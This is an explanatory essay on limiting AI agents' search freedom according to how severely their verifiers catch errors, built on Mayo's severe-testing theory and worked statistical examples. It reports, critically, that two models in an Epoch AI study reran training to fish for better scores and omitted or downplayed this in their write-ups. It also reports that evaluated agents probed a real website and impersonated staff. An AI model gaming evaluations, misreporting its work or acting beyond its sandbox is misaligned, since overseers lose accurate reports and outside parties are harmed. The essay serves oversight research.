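# Matching an AI agent's freedom to explore to the severity of its verification

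## The proposal and its terms

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that works through a task in steps. It writes something, tries it out, looks at the result and continues. Much of what agents now produce comes from search, in which the agent makes many attempts at a proof or a piece of software and a separate procedure selects the ones worth keeping. A wider search finds more right answers, but also more wrong answers that pass this selection.

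One proposal is to let an agent search more widely only where the verifier, the procedure that accepts or rejects its attempts, reliably catches errors.

The standard behind "reliably" comes from the philosophy of statistics. Deborah Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, holds that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found a flaw if there were one. She calls that probability severity. Passing an easy test provides little evidence for a claim, however well the claim fits the data. The proposal applies this idea to permissions.

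Two events from the autumn of 2026 make this question practical. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, Owen and Bye tested two leading models for the research group Epoch AI by having them invent a new way of training language models. They reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that the models reached at most 15% of the gain from a recent human method and overstated their results in the write-ups.

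### Agent, candidate, verifier, gate

Suppose someone asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order. The program the agent writes is a candidate, a term that also covers a proof, an answer or a change to an agent's own instructions. A verifier then accepts or rejects the candidate. The first verifier in this example consists of three tests: the program must turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3; turn 2, 1 into 1, 2; and return an empty list for an empty list. The gate is the rule that nobody may use the program unless the verifier accepts it. After a rejection, the agent writes another candidate and the loop starts again.

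Many wrong programs pass these tests. One goes through the list once, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. This sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly but turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3. Another removes repeated numbers before sorting. It passes because no test contains a repeated number, but it would lose entries from a user's list of prices if any were the same. A fourth and fifth test would catch both programs, but the number of possible lists is infinite, and some other mistake would still get through.

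The second verifier requires the agent to supply, along with the program, a formal proof that for every list the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker rejects the proof if any step is invalid. If the checker is sound, neither of the two wrong programs can pass, because no valid proof exists for them. The statement about order and content is a specification, and the three tests are a cruder one. Both define what a candidate has to satisfy, and the verifier checks nothing else.

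Many working gates are less definite than either of these. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes a commercial platform that reads its agents' records, drafts a change to the agents, has a verifier approve the change and releases it with no human author. The verifier is often another language model acting as judge. One such judge scored training datasets for diversity, and a dataset that scored too low was kept out of training. The judge was instructed to mark down lopsided datasets, but in one series of 40 runs, over four degrees of lopsidedness, it returned 0.250 every time. Nobody had noticed, because it always returned a number rather than an error.

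### Four quantities

Whether a verifier deserves trust depends on a few quantities. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate. The true acceptance rate, t, is the probability that it accepts a correct one. The base rate, p, is the share of the agent's candidates that are correct before any checking. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is what a user of the output cares about.

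Wang and Qi measured f and t for one judge by having it mark 80 recorded runs of a simulated airline customer-service agent as successes or failures. They compared its marks with the results of a trusted check, which in nearly every case tested whether the airline's database ended in the correct state. The judge accepted 10% of the failed runs and rejected 21% of the successful ones, so f was 0.10 and t was 0.79. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidates from agents of different ability. Its last row uses the same t with a hypothetical f one hundred times smaller.

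| Base rate p | f | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 500 | 500 | 395 | 50 | 89% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 900 | 79 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 990 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 | 990 | 8 | 1 | 89% |

With the same judge, the output is respectable when the agent is right half the time and nearly worthless when it is right once in a hundred tries. This matters because wide search is most attractive on hard problems, where the base rate is low. Improving t helps little, since even a judge that never rejected a right candidate would lift the third row only from 7% to about 9%. Cutting f restores the precision of the first row, so the proposal depends on catching errors rather than on accuracy in general.

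Mayo insists that a highly probable claim differs from a well-probed one, and the table shows that a claim can be one without being the other. Precision is the probability that an accepted candidate is right. It depends on the agent's base rate, p, which may be unknown. The false acceptance rate, f, reflects how well the verifier probes, and someone can measure it without knowing p. But f is an average over the mistakes an agent tends to make, so a different agent may have a different f with the same verifier.

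Measured values of f may also be unreliable. The judge's four false acceptances all came from four runs of one task, and Wang and Qi put the upper confidence bound on f near 0.37. At that value, the precision in the second row would fall from 47% to about 19%. They also calculate that showing f to be at most 0.05 takes about 59 separate failed tasks with no false acceptances. By the same calculation, the 0.001 in the last row would take about 3,000.

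*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false positive rates above 20% for the verifiers built into several benchmarks for agents that operate a computer through its screen, taking the paper's own verifier as the reference. The paper also counts as failures 8 of 30 runs that human annotators had marked as successful, and calls this a false positive rate of 0.27. Since all 30 runs had been accepted, 0.27 is the share of accepted runs that failed, which means the annotators' precision was 73%. It does not give f, which would require knowing how many failed runs the annotators saw.

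### The four parts of exploratory freedom

Exploratory freedom, or "search," covers four permissions, each of which affects the verifier differently: search width, access to verdicts, training on verdicts, and reach.

Search width, N, is the number of candidates an agent may submit to the verifier in one search. The sorting agent might get one attempt or ten thousand. Each wrong candidate is another chance of a false acceptance, and Mayo lists "trying and trying again" among the practices that can all but guarantee an impressive result where there is nothing to find. Owen and Bye describe a clear case in the Epoch AI study, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Their results were compared with those of a human technique, new to both models, in which a model teaches itself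 from its previous mistakes. When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the scores; Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the evaluators allowed for slower training and left out the reruns. Readers of either write-up would have thought N was far smaller than it was, so a limit on width requires someone other than the agent to count the attempts.

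Access to verdicts is a separate permission. An agent can write a hundred sorting programs for someone else to test without seeing the results. If it does see them, it can learn that its program failed on the input 2, 1 and repair the fault, as in most useful debugging. It can also learn enough about the tests to write a program that stores the three expected answers and sorts nothing. Physicists already restrict this kind of access. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) recommends that agents tune an analysis on simulated data only and keep the observed data for one final test, so that the tuning cannot adapt to chance fluctuations in the observed data.

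When a developer trains the model on the verdicts, they continue to affect the agent after the search ends. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more of whatever the verifier accepted. If the incorrect one-pass sorting program passed the three tests, later versions of the agent will tend to write one-pass sorting programs too. Training can therefore change both p and f. Wang and Qi's platform lets edits to an agent's instructions take effect without human approval but requires a person to sign off on changes to its weights.

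Reach means the actions with outside effects that an agent may take while it searches. The sorting agent might run its programs in a sealed environment or on a shop's live database. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how, in October 2026, agents under evaluation probed the group's real website and impersonated its staff. A verifier that inspects finished candidates cannot prevent such harm, because it happens before the inspection. Reversing a change does not always help either. In Wang and Qi's simulations, three approved changes to an agent altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live. Restoring the saved instructions brought back the old behaviour but could not reverse outcomes already delivered.

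The size of the possible loss also matters. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that for any imperfect verifier, there is a loss above which none of its verdicts justifies acting. For example, if an agent estimates a 10% chance that its premise is false and the verifier is right 90% of the time, a confirmation lowers that chance to about 1.2%. If the loss from acting on a false premise is more than about 82 times the loss from doing nothing, the agent should still do nothing, and the check was wasted.

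### Two literatures

The proposal joins two bodies of work that have had little contact. In the philosophy of statistics, severity is still contested. Mayo (2025) answers critics who deny that a method's error probabilities should count at all once the data are in. She ended her 2024 lecture by asking how far machine learning can have error control, and left the question open. Researchers who build and check agents have written a good deal about verifiers and about autonomy. As of December 2026, no published work appears to derive a limit on an agent's autonomy from Mayo's severity.

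Several papers come close to this proposal. Grosso and colleagues state the intuition that the hard boundary between valid and invalid proofs in Lean "allows agents to explore aggressively while failures remain detectable and recoverable", and that physics has nothing like it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as a privilege with a budget of money, risk and human attention, and warns against handing agents large tasks whose results are hard to verify. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) is closer in spirit to Mayo. It complains that agents often design studies that could not have refuted the hypothesis and seldom disclose every test they tried. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential hypothesis testing, a statistical method for evidence that arrives step by step, to agents' verifiers.

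*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines how much checking a given volume of output needs. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain no false claims or two. To be 80% sure that it contains none, a reader who finds no error must have checked 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, so the number of checks must grow with the output.

Wang and Qi come closest to offering a working rule. A change may go live unattended only if someone has measured the verifier's strength and found it adequate, and the platform has kept the old version. They measure strength by the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference, which is not quite what a severe tester would want. Two of their verifiers scored almost the same, 0.70 and 0.67, though one had an f of 0.10 and the other 0.21. The difference is not statistically significant on so few tasks, but Wang and Qi advise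 a separate limit on f where false acceptances would do serious harm. Their data do not establish how strong a verifier must be to be adequate.

The closest formal result is a robotics lemma in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026). It keeps the risk of a bad plan below a chosen level by capping the number of tries multiplied by the false acceptance rate, f. The lemma assumes that f stays under the same ceiling whatever the planner has already tried and whatever verdicts it has seen. That is plausible for a verifier whose errors are random noise, but much less so for three fixed tests whose results the agent can read.

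## How severe-testing theory measures a test

A program that passes three known tests may sort lists correctly, or the tests may have missed the cases where it fails. The philosopher Karl Popper saw the same problem with whole theories. Mayo's *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* recounts his observation that Freud's and Adler's theories could each explain a man who jumps into the water to save a child, and could equally explain a man who does not. Since no behaviour could count against either theory, behaviour that fit the theory was not evidence for it. Popper concluded that data support a hypothesis only if they come from a sincere attempt to refute it.

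Popper doubted that any formula could capture this demand. He also refused to say that surviving hard tests makes a hypothesis reliable, because he saw that as the inductive reasoning he rejected. Mayo and Cox (2006) point out in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* that Popper regarded a hypothesis's test record as a report on the past that warrants no claim about future applications. But someone deciding whether to use a tested program needs to know how it is likely to perform in the future. Mayo fills this gap with error probabilities, the rates at which a method leads to wrong conclusions, which statisticians can often calculate.

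### Two requirements and two conditions

Mayo gives the severity requirement in a weak and a strong form. The weak form says that there is no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it may be false. If a method was almost certain to produce agreement with the claim and had little or no ability to find flaws, Mayo calls the agreement "bad evidence, no test". The strong form adds that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none.

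A person can consistently accept the weak form and reject the strong one. They would say that three easy tests show nothing about a program, and neither do three million hard ones. A gate relies on the strong form because it lets candidates through when they pass.

Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos turned the requirement into two conditions. A claim H passes a test severely with data x if:

- (S-1) x agrees with H; and
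- (S-2) if H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees less well with H than x does.

S-1 concerns the result that occurred, and S-2 concerns results that could have occurred but did not. When a verifier only accepts or rejects, an acceptance satisfies S-1, and the probability in S-2 is the probability of rejecting a wrong candidate, 1 − f. The airline judge that Wang and Qi measured has an f of 0.10, so its probability of rejecting a wrong candidate is 0.90.

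This figure is an average over the mistakes in their sample, whereas severity always concerns a particular mistake. The three sorting tests would certainly expose a program that sorts in descending order but would never expose one that drops repeated numbers, so passing them is excellent evidence against the first mistake and no evidence against the second.

### A worked example

Mayo's standard illustration is a water plant whose cooling system should keep the mean temperature of discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. After an accident, engineers take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the mean of all 100 measurements has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The null hypothesis, the default claim under test, is that the true mean μ is 150 or lower. The engineers' measurements average 152 degrees.

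An ordinary significance test rejects the null hypothesis at about this point, because a plant running at exactly 150 would produce a sample mean of 152 or more only about 2.3% of the time. The test indicates that the water is too warm without indicating by how much. Severity gives an answer for each possible amount. For the claim that μ is above some value μ₁, a less favourable result is a lower sample mean, so

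SEV(μ > μ₁) = P(sample mean ≤ 152; μ = μ₁) = Φ(152 − μ₁)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at or below z. The formula assumes μ = μ₁ because that is the hardest case. If the claim is false, μ may also be lower than μ₁, but that would make a low sample mean even more probable.

| Claim | 152 − μ₁ | Severity of the claim | Power of the test if μ = μ₁ |
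|---|---|---|---|
| Mean above 150 | 2 | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Mean above 151 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| Mean above 152 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean above 153 | −1 | 0.159 | 0.841 |

The data are good evidence that the mean exceeds 150 and fairly good evidence that it exceeds 151. They are poor evidence that it exceeds 153, the level at which Mayo imagines an ecological emergency, because a sample mean above 152 would occur 84% of the time even if the true mean were exactly 153.

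Power, in the last column, is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the true mean has a given value. The table shows that high power to detect a mean of 153 makes a rejection weaker evidence for 153, not stronger. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast will also go off for a house fire, so the alarm alone is not good evidence of a house fire.

Severity also depends on the observed result, while power does not. If the engineers had observed 153, the severity of "above 152" would have been 0.841 instead of 0.500. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* (2026), disputes the common description of severity as power recalculated at the observed value. When a test rejects the null hypothesis, severity and the recalculated power are opposite tails of one distribution and add up to 1. When it does not reject, they are equal but mean different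 things.

The significance level, by contrast, is the rate of false rejections that the tester will tolerate when the true mean is 150, here about 2.5%. The tester chooses it before seeing any data. The severity of "above 150" equals one minus the observed P-value (1 − 0.023), but that P-value does not directly give the severity of "above 151" or "above 153".

The severity of 0.977 is the probability of a lower reading if the mean is 150 degrees, not the probability that the water is warmer than 150. The two are easy to confuse because a statistician who began by treating all temperatures as equally probable would also put the probability that the water is warmer than 150 at 97.7%. If such cooling systems almost never fail, that probability could be far lower while the severity stayed the same. This is the basis of the base-rate objection to Mayo's theory. Mayo's own example of a probable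 but untested claim is the existence of the Higgs particle, which physicists thought very likely well before 2012, when they could first say that they had tested for it well.

A verifier's acceptance is most like a test that finds nothing wrong. Suppose the engineers observe 151, which is too low to reject the null hypothesis. The severity of "the mean is at most 150" is then only 0.159, because a plant running slightly too warm would often have given a reading that low. The severity rises to 0.841 for "at most 152" and 0.977 for "at most 153". A clean result is therefore evidence only against errors big enough for the test to have caught.

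### What search does to a test

Search can lower severity without changing any measurements. Suppose a company owns 20 such plants, all running at exactly 150 degrees, and an inspector reports only the plant with the warmest sample. The chance that all 20 sample means stay below 152 is 0.977^20, or about 0.63. If the reported plant's sample mean is 152, the severity of "this plant is above 150" is therefore about 0.63. With 100 plants, it would be about 0.10, because a sample mean that high is more likely to occur somewhere when more plants are searched.

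Mayo and Cox give the example of an investigator who tests 20 independent effects and reports only the smallest P-value, about 0.05. If none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one P-value this small is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. Besides the high long-run error rate, they object that the procedure did a poor job of telling a real effect from chance in this particular case, even if the effect later turns out to be real.

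Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects. They occur when someone selects or generates the data, the hypothesis or the test criterion in a way that violates the minimal severity requirement, seriously alters the severity, or makes it impossible to assess. If nobody recorded how many plants the inspector visited, for example, nobody can calculate the severity, and Mayo then treats it as low. The same problem arises with agents. Readers of the Epoch AI write-ups could not calculate the severity because the models had mostly left out their reruns.

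When no formula is available, an experiment can sometimes show how easily a search succeeds. Mayo describes an example from the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce. A Dr Playfair had found a formula linking the specific gravity of several elements to their atomic weight, but in half the cases he had adjusted the formula after seeing the numbers. Peirce paired the specific gravities of some elements with the atomic weights of others, so that no law could hold, and found about as many agreements as Playfair had. An evaluator could test an agent the same way, by having it search where there is nothing to find and counting how many results the verifier accepts.

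An investigator who reports the whole search can correct for it. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 20 tests must reach 0.0025 instead of 0.05. The number of significant results is also informative. Among 20 tests of nonexistent effects, one or more will reach the 5% level 64% of the time, but four or more will do so less than 2% of the time.

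Counting every test can even turn apparent support for a theory into evidence against it. In *Tour III Auditing* (2018), a later part of the same book, Mayo describes William Sewell's study of the infant care that Freudian psychologists recommended, such as breast-feeding and gradual weaning. Sewell ran 460 significance tests. At the 5% level, 18 were significant, 11 of them in the direction the Freudians expected, whereas chance alone would have produced about 23 significant results. Someone looking for support would have published only the 11, but Sewell counted all 460 tests and concluded that the results cast serious doubt on the advice.

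### When searching does no harm

Not every search weakens its result. Mayo and Cox compare the hunt through 20 effects with a police search through a database of DNA profiles. The police check a profile from the crime scene against one person after another and declare the first match to be the source. Mayo and Cox hold that this search needs no correction like the one for reporting the smallest P-value, even though the two procedures look the same on the surface.

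Mayo and Cox point out that the two cases risk different errors. The investigator with 20 effects may be reporting an effect that does not exist. At the crime scene, somebody certainly left the DNA, so the only possible mistake is to name the wrong person. At most one person is the source, so every non-match also practically clears somebody and slightly raises the chance that one of the others is guilty. Nineteen insignificant effects do not make the twentieth more likely to be real. Mayo and Cox also assume that a DNA test hardly ever matches the wrong person, so each comparison is already severe.

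Statisticians disagree about this case. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) illustrates the opposing view with a card trick in which a performer looks through a pack for the ten of diamonds and then holds it up, impressing nobody. On that view, searching some 14 million profiles of convicted felons in the FBI's database would make a match much weaker evidence. Most Bayesian statisticians, who treat evidence as a change in the probability of a hypothesis, reply that the search makes the match stronger because it has ruled out everyone else in the database. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the extreme case of a database that covers the whole population, where the search would rule out everyone else. Mayo agrees with the Bayesians' conclusion, and in *Tour III Auditing* she calls it absurd to think that a probe becomes less stringent as the non-matches accumulate.

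A DNA search is safe if false matches are very rare compared with the size of the database, or if the search eliminates every alternative. Suppose the source is not in a database of 14 million profiles. If the test wrongly matches one person in a billion, the search will name an innocent person about 1.4% of the time. If it wrongly matches one person in a million, the database will contain about 14 false matches, and stopping at the first will be useless. But if the source is certain to be in the database, the test never misses the source and only one profile matches, that profile must be the source's, whatever the false-match rate.

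An agent's search can usually rely only on the first of these. A correct sorting program certainly exists, just as somebody certainly left the DNA. But many different programs are correct, and rejecting a thousand wrong ones is no evidence that the next one is right. Any protection for the agent's user must therefore come from a low false acceptance rate.

The DNA case also bears on an old rule against using the same data both to arrive at a hypothesis and to test it. Mayo (2008) rejects the rule with the example of measuring a kitchen table with a ruler. The claim about the table's length comes from the same reading that supports it, which is harmless because the table's real length constrains the reading. She also denies that stating a hypothesis in advance is enough, since a tester can still interpret or report the results selectively.

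### Free conjecture and strict acceptance

Severe-testing theory doesn't restrict what anyone may guess. Popper thought science proceeds by conjectures, and he preferred bold, improbable ones because they rule out more, which gives a test more chances to refute them. He was strict only about what happens to a conjecture after someone proposes it.

Mayo takes the same position in *Tour III Auditing*, through the fictional Dr Hack, who runs a drug company. His drug fails on all ten outcomes the trial set out to measure. He then has an analyst slice the data until some subgroup shows a benefit, and reports that benefit to shareholders and doctors without mentioning the slicing. His defenders argue that researchers should be free to explore. Mayo agrees but insists that someone test the results of exploration independently or defend them separately. Hack's fault was presenting the product of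 a long search as the result of a single test.

Exploration can therefore use a looser standard than acceptance. A study that screens tens of thousands of genes for a link with a disease would miss many real links if it used the Bonferroni correction. Yosef Benjamini and Yoav Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of findings that are false. They applied it to 15 tests from a trial of a heart treatment. Three results were significant under the Bonferroni correction, and controlling the false discovery rate at 5% added a fourth, lower mortality. A list with a few false entries is useful to a laboratory that will retest each one, but it is dangerous if a clinic relies on it without retesting.

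Whether the history of a search matters then depends on the final test. Suppose an agent tries ten thousand programs, picks one and submits it to tests that played no part in the search. However wildly it searched, it had only one chance to pass those tests by luck. But if the tests that decide acceptance also guided the search, each of the ten thousand attempts counts as a chance to pass by luck.

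On this reading, an agent could explore without limit as long as its result faces a strict, unused test at the end. The argument that severe testing justifies autonomy starts here, but it needs more than Popper provides. Popper liked to say that our hypotheses suffer in our stead, since a refuted conjecture harms nobody. That holds for a program in a sealed environment, but a refuted conjecture can do harm if an agent tries it out on a shop's live database.

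### Whether more data makes a test more severe

A gate based on severity would need a pass mark, such as 0.95. Glymour proves that with a fixed pass mark, severity does not converge on the right answer as the amount of data grows. Suppose the true mean at the water plant is exactly 153, so that the claim "above 153" is just barely false. The severity of that claim is the position of the observed mean within its own distribution, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A pass mark of 0.95 will therefore let the false claim through 5% of the time, however large the sample. By contrast, the test's power, which is its probability of rejecting the null hypothesis, approaches 1 for any fixed mean above 150 as measurements accumulate.

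The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true value lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. If the true mean were 152.9, the severity of "above 153" would fall towards 0 as the sample grew, and if it were 153.1, the severity would rise towards 1. Ordinary significance tests behave the same way at their own boundary: a plant at exactly 150 degrees will fail a 2.5% test 2.5% of the time, however large the sample. The comparison with power is therefore a weaker objection to severity than it looks.

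Glymour's remedy is to raise the pass mark towards 1 as the sample grows. For any one boundary value, the chance of wrongly passing the claim then falls towards zero, although Glymour notes that no single schedule for raising the mark achieves this uniformly for all values. With a fixed pass mark, a gate's error rate in borderline cases stays the same however thoroughly it tests each candidate, so the mark must rise along with the testing to lower that rate.

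### Rivals that nobody has considered

Condition S-2 concerns how the test would have turned out if the claim were false. The alternatives to a claimed temperature are a range of other numbers, whereas the alternatives to general relativity include every rival theory, even those nobody has thought of. Nobody can calculate how probable an observation is under a theory that does not yet exist, and critics infer from this that high-level theories can never pass a severe test.

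Mayo's reply is to test smaller claims. In the 1960s, some rival theories to general relativity predicted that massive bodies such as the Earth and the Moon would slightly violate the equivalence principle, a basic assumption about how gravity acts. Between 1969 and 1975, scientists timed signals travelling to the Moon and back precisely enough to detect this violation, and they found none. Mayo and Cox regard this as good evidence that the effect is absent and that general relativity is correct in this respect, but not as evidence for the whole theory.

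Answering a series of limited questions can still overturn a widely held theory. Biologists long believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Mayo describes how Stanley Prusiner and other researchers studied a group of fatal brain diseases by asking one limited question at a time. Boiling, ultraviolet light and other treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria did not stop the infection, but substances that destroy proteins did. Mice that lacked a particular protein did not catch the disease, but they became vulnerable when the researchers restored it. Each question had only a few possible answers, so the researchers knew what to expect if a given answer was wrong. Together, the results suggested that the infectious agent was a protein.

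A sceptic can still say that all these results have some other explanation that nobody has named. Mayo answers that a sceptic could say this about any results. Anyone who relied on this objection would reject true claims as readily as false ones and could never learn that a claim was correct.

That is a good answer to the sceptic, but it doesn't refute the critics' main point. Mayo defends severe testing by narrowing the claims that pass, and a theory as a whole remains less well tested than its parts. Software has the same problem, because any severity figure for a set of tests covers only the mistakes that someone thought to include.

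### Bayesian versions of severity

Some Bayesians agree that severity matters but deny that Mayo measures it properly. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) change the normal temperature in the water plant example from 150 degrees to 100 and keep the engineers' observation at 152. The severity of the claim "above 153" is still 0.16, although the water is now 52 degrees warmer than it should be and an emergency at 153 seems imminent. They conclude that a measure of severity has to take account of what is normal and which hypotheses are competing.

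Their own tool, the Bayes factor, does so by dividing the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. In the original example, a reading of 152 is about 4.5 times as probable if the mean is 153 as it is if the mean is 150. With a normal temperature of 100, the ratio becomes enormous. This is consistent with the severity of 0.16, because the Bayes factor compares 153 with one other value, while severity measures how well the data rule out every value up to 153. The data do not rule out 152.5, for example. In the changed example, the claim that the water is far above normal would pass with a severity of almost 1, and that is reason enough to act. Mayo says that deciding whether to act would also require weighing the losses. But van Dongen and colleagues are right that someone who looked only at the severity of "above 153" would learn too little about the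 danger.

They treat severity as a matter of how specific a hypothesis is. Their example is an imaginary trial of two treatments for traumatised veterans. The vague hypothesis is that the first treatment succeeds less than half the time and the second more than half. The specific one is that the success rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. They compare each hypothesis with a model in which every success rate is equally probable. The table gives the Bayes factors when the data fit the predictions well, with observed success rates of exactly 25% and 75%.

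| Patients per treatment | Specific hypothesis | Vague hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.37 | 2.64 |
| 20 | 16.53 | 3.89 |

The specific hypothesis gains more support from 8 patients in total than the vague one gains from 40. It also loses support much faster if the success rates fall outside its narrow ranges. Van Dongen and colleagues therefore measure the severity of a planned test by its expected evidential value, which is the average size of the logarithm of the Bayes factor across all the test's possible results. A test scores highly if it is likely to produce strong evidence in either direction.

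This measure applies before the data arrive. After that, the Bayes factor is the same however the researcher obtained the data, as van Dongen and colleagues concede. Many Bayesians regard this as a strength. They accept the likelihood principle, by which all the evidence in an experiment lies in how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. On that view, it makes no sense to discount a result because of other results the researcher might have reported.

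Mayo argues in *Tour III Auditing* that a search can produce an impressive Bayes factor as easily as an impressive P-value. Suppose a researcher tests many effects, finds one that lies 2.5 standard errors from zero and uses the best-fitting value as the alternative hypothesis. The data are then about 20 times as probable under that alternative as under the null hypothesis. If the two hypotheses started at even odds, the alternative now has a probability of about 0.95. Yet if 100 independent effects are tested and none is real, there is a 46% chance that at least one will reach 2.5 standard errors in the positive direction. A Bayesian can answer that a hypothesis found by searching should start with much lower odds. Mayo accepts that Bayesians could control error rates this way, but objects that using a Bayes factor doesn't require them to.

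For someone setting up a gate, the two camps disagree less than this suggests, because the gate has to be in place before the agent searches. At that stage both take the number of attempts into account, since van Dongen and colleagues also want a test's design to limit the probability of misleading evidence. They disagree about a search that has already taken place without such a limit. Mayo would count all the earlier attempts against the accepted candidate, while a strict follower of the likelihood principle would consider only how probable the candidate's results are if it is right and if it is wrong.

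## How many candidates a verifier can support

Suppose a verifier rejects a thousand candidates and then accepts one. Whether the rejections should count against the accepted candidate depends on what the user wants to know. If no correct candidate exists, each additional try raises the risk of accepting a wrong one. But on a single task, the chance that an accepted candidate is right does not depend on the number of tries. A limit on search width has to account for both facts.

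The calculations below assume independent tries, as when an agent writes each program afresh without seeing earlier verdicts.

### When there is nothing right to find

Suppose an agent faces a task it cannot solve, so that all its candidates are wrong. The verifier rejects each one with probability 1 − f, and all N of them with probability (1 − f)^N. The probability of at least one false acceptance is therefore

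1 − (1 − f)^N

This is the same calculation as for the 20 water plants, with f in place of the 2.3% chance of a warm sample. The severity of the search as a whole is (1 − f)^N. The risk is at most N × f, and is close to that when N × f is small, so an agent can make about α/f tries before the risk reaches a chosen level α. The table gives the exact limits for α = 0.05.

| False acceptance rate f | Tries allowed |
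|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 51 |
| 0.0001 | 512 |
| 0.000001 | about 51,000 |

The airline judge, with an f of 0.10, cannot support even one try at this standard. N × f is still an upper limit on the risk when the tries are not independent, provided f is correct for each one. Near-copies of one wrong program tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the risk. Soh and Lim's robotics lemma caps the same product.

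This limit can make a search useless. An agent that is right once in a hundred tries needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of producing at least one right candidate. In general, it needs about 3/p tries, where p is the chance that any one try is right. With f = 0.01 it gets five tries, which will include a right candidate less than 5% of the time. Keeping the risk at 5% over 300 tries requires an f of at most about 0.00017. As a rule of thumb, the verifier has to accept wrong candidates about 60 times less often than the agent produces right ones.

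### When a right candidate is within reach

Now suppose the agent can solve the task, with a probability p of being right on each try. A try can end in three ways. The verifier accepts a right candidate with probability tp, accepts a wrong one with probability f(1 − p), and otherwise rejects. If the search stops at the first acceptance, the probability that the accepted candidate is right is

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

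Precision does not depend on N, because a rejection does not change the odds on the next try. A candidate that passes on the five-hundredth try is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first, as long as p stays the same. With t = 1 and p = 0.01, precision is about 50% if f is 0.01 and 99% if f is 0.0001.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the probability that such a search submits a right answer. Let s = tp + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts any one try. Then

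success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, so success never falls as N grows, and it levels off at the precision. The table applies the formula to the example above.

| f | N | Right answer | Wrong answer | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.2% | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 43.5% | 43.1% | 13.4% |
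| 0.01 | 1,000 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 90.3% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 63.1% | 0.6% | 36.2% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

After ten tries the two verifiers give almost the same success, so someone who looked only at that column might choose the cheaper one. Iyengar proves that the success lost to false acceptances is at most N × f, with f averaged over the tasks. Staying within the limit of α/f tries therefore also keeps success within α of what the same verifier would achieve if it never accepted a wrong candidate.

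A weak verifier also makes a search look efficient. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of tries until the first acceptance is 1/s. That is about 50 tries with f = 0.01 and 99 with f = 0.0001. The search with the weaker verifier takes about half as many tries because about half of such searches end in a false acceptance.

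Their formula for the penalty for using an imperfect verifier contains the difference t − f, a common summary of a test's quality. That difference alone can be misleading. A verifier with t = 1 and f = 0.1 has the same difference as one with t = 0.9 and f = 0, but if p = 0.01, the first has a precision of 9% and the second has a precision of 100%.

### Why wide searches become less reliable

If N does not affect precision on one task, a wide search can become less reliable only across many tasks. Take the better verifier, with f = 0.0001, and a batch in which half the tasks have p = 0.01 and the agent cannot solve the other half. With 100 tries per task, 97.5% of the accepted candidates are right. This falls to 90% with 1,000 tries, 61% with 10,000, and 50% with 100,000. By the thousandth try the agent has finished nearly all the solvable tasks, so the remaining tries go to the unsolvable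 ones, where any accepted candidate is wrong.

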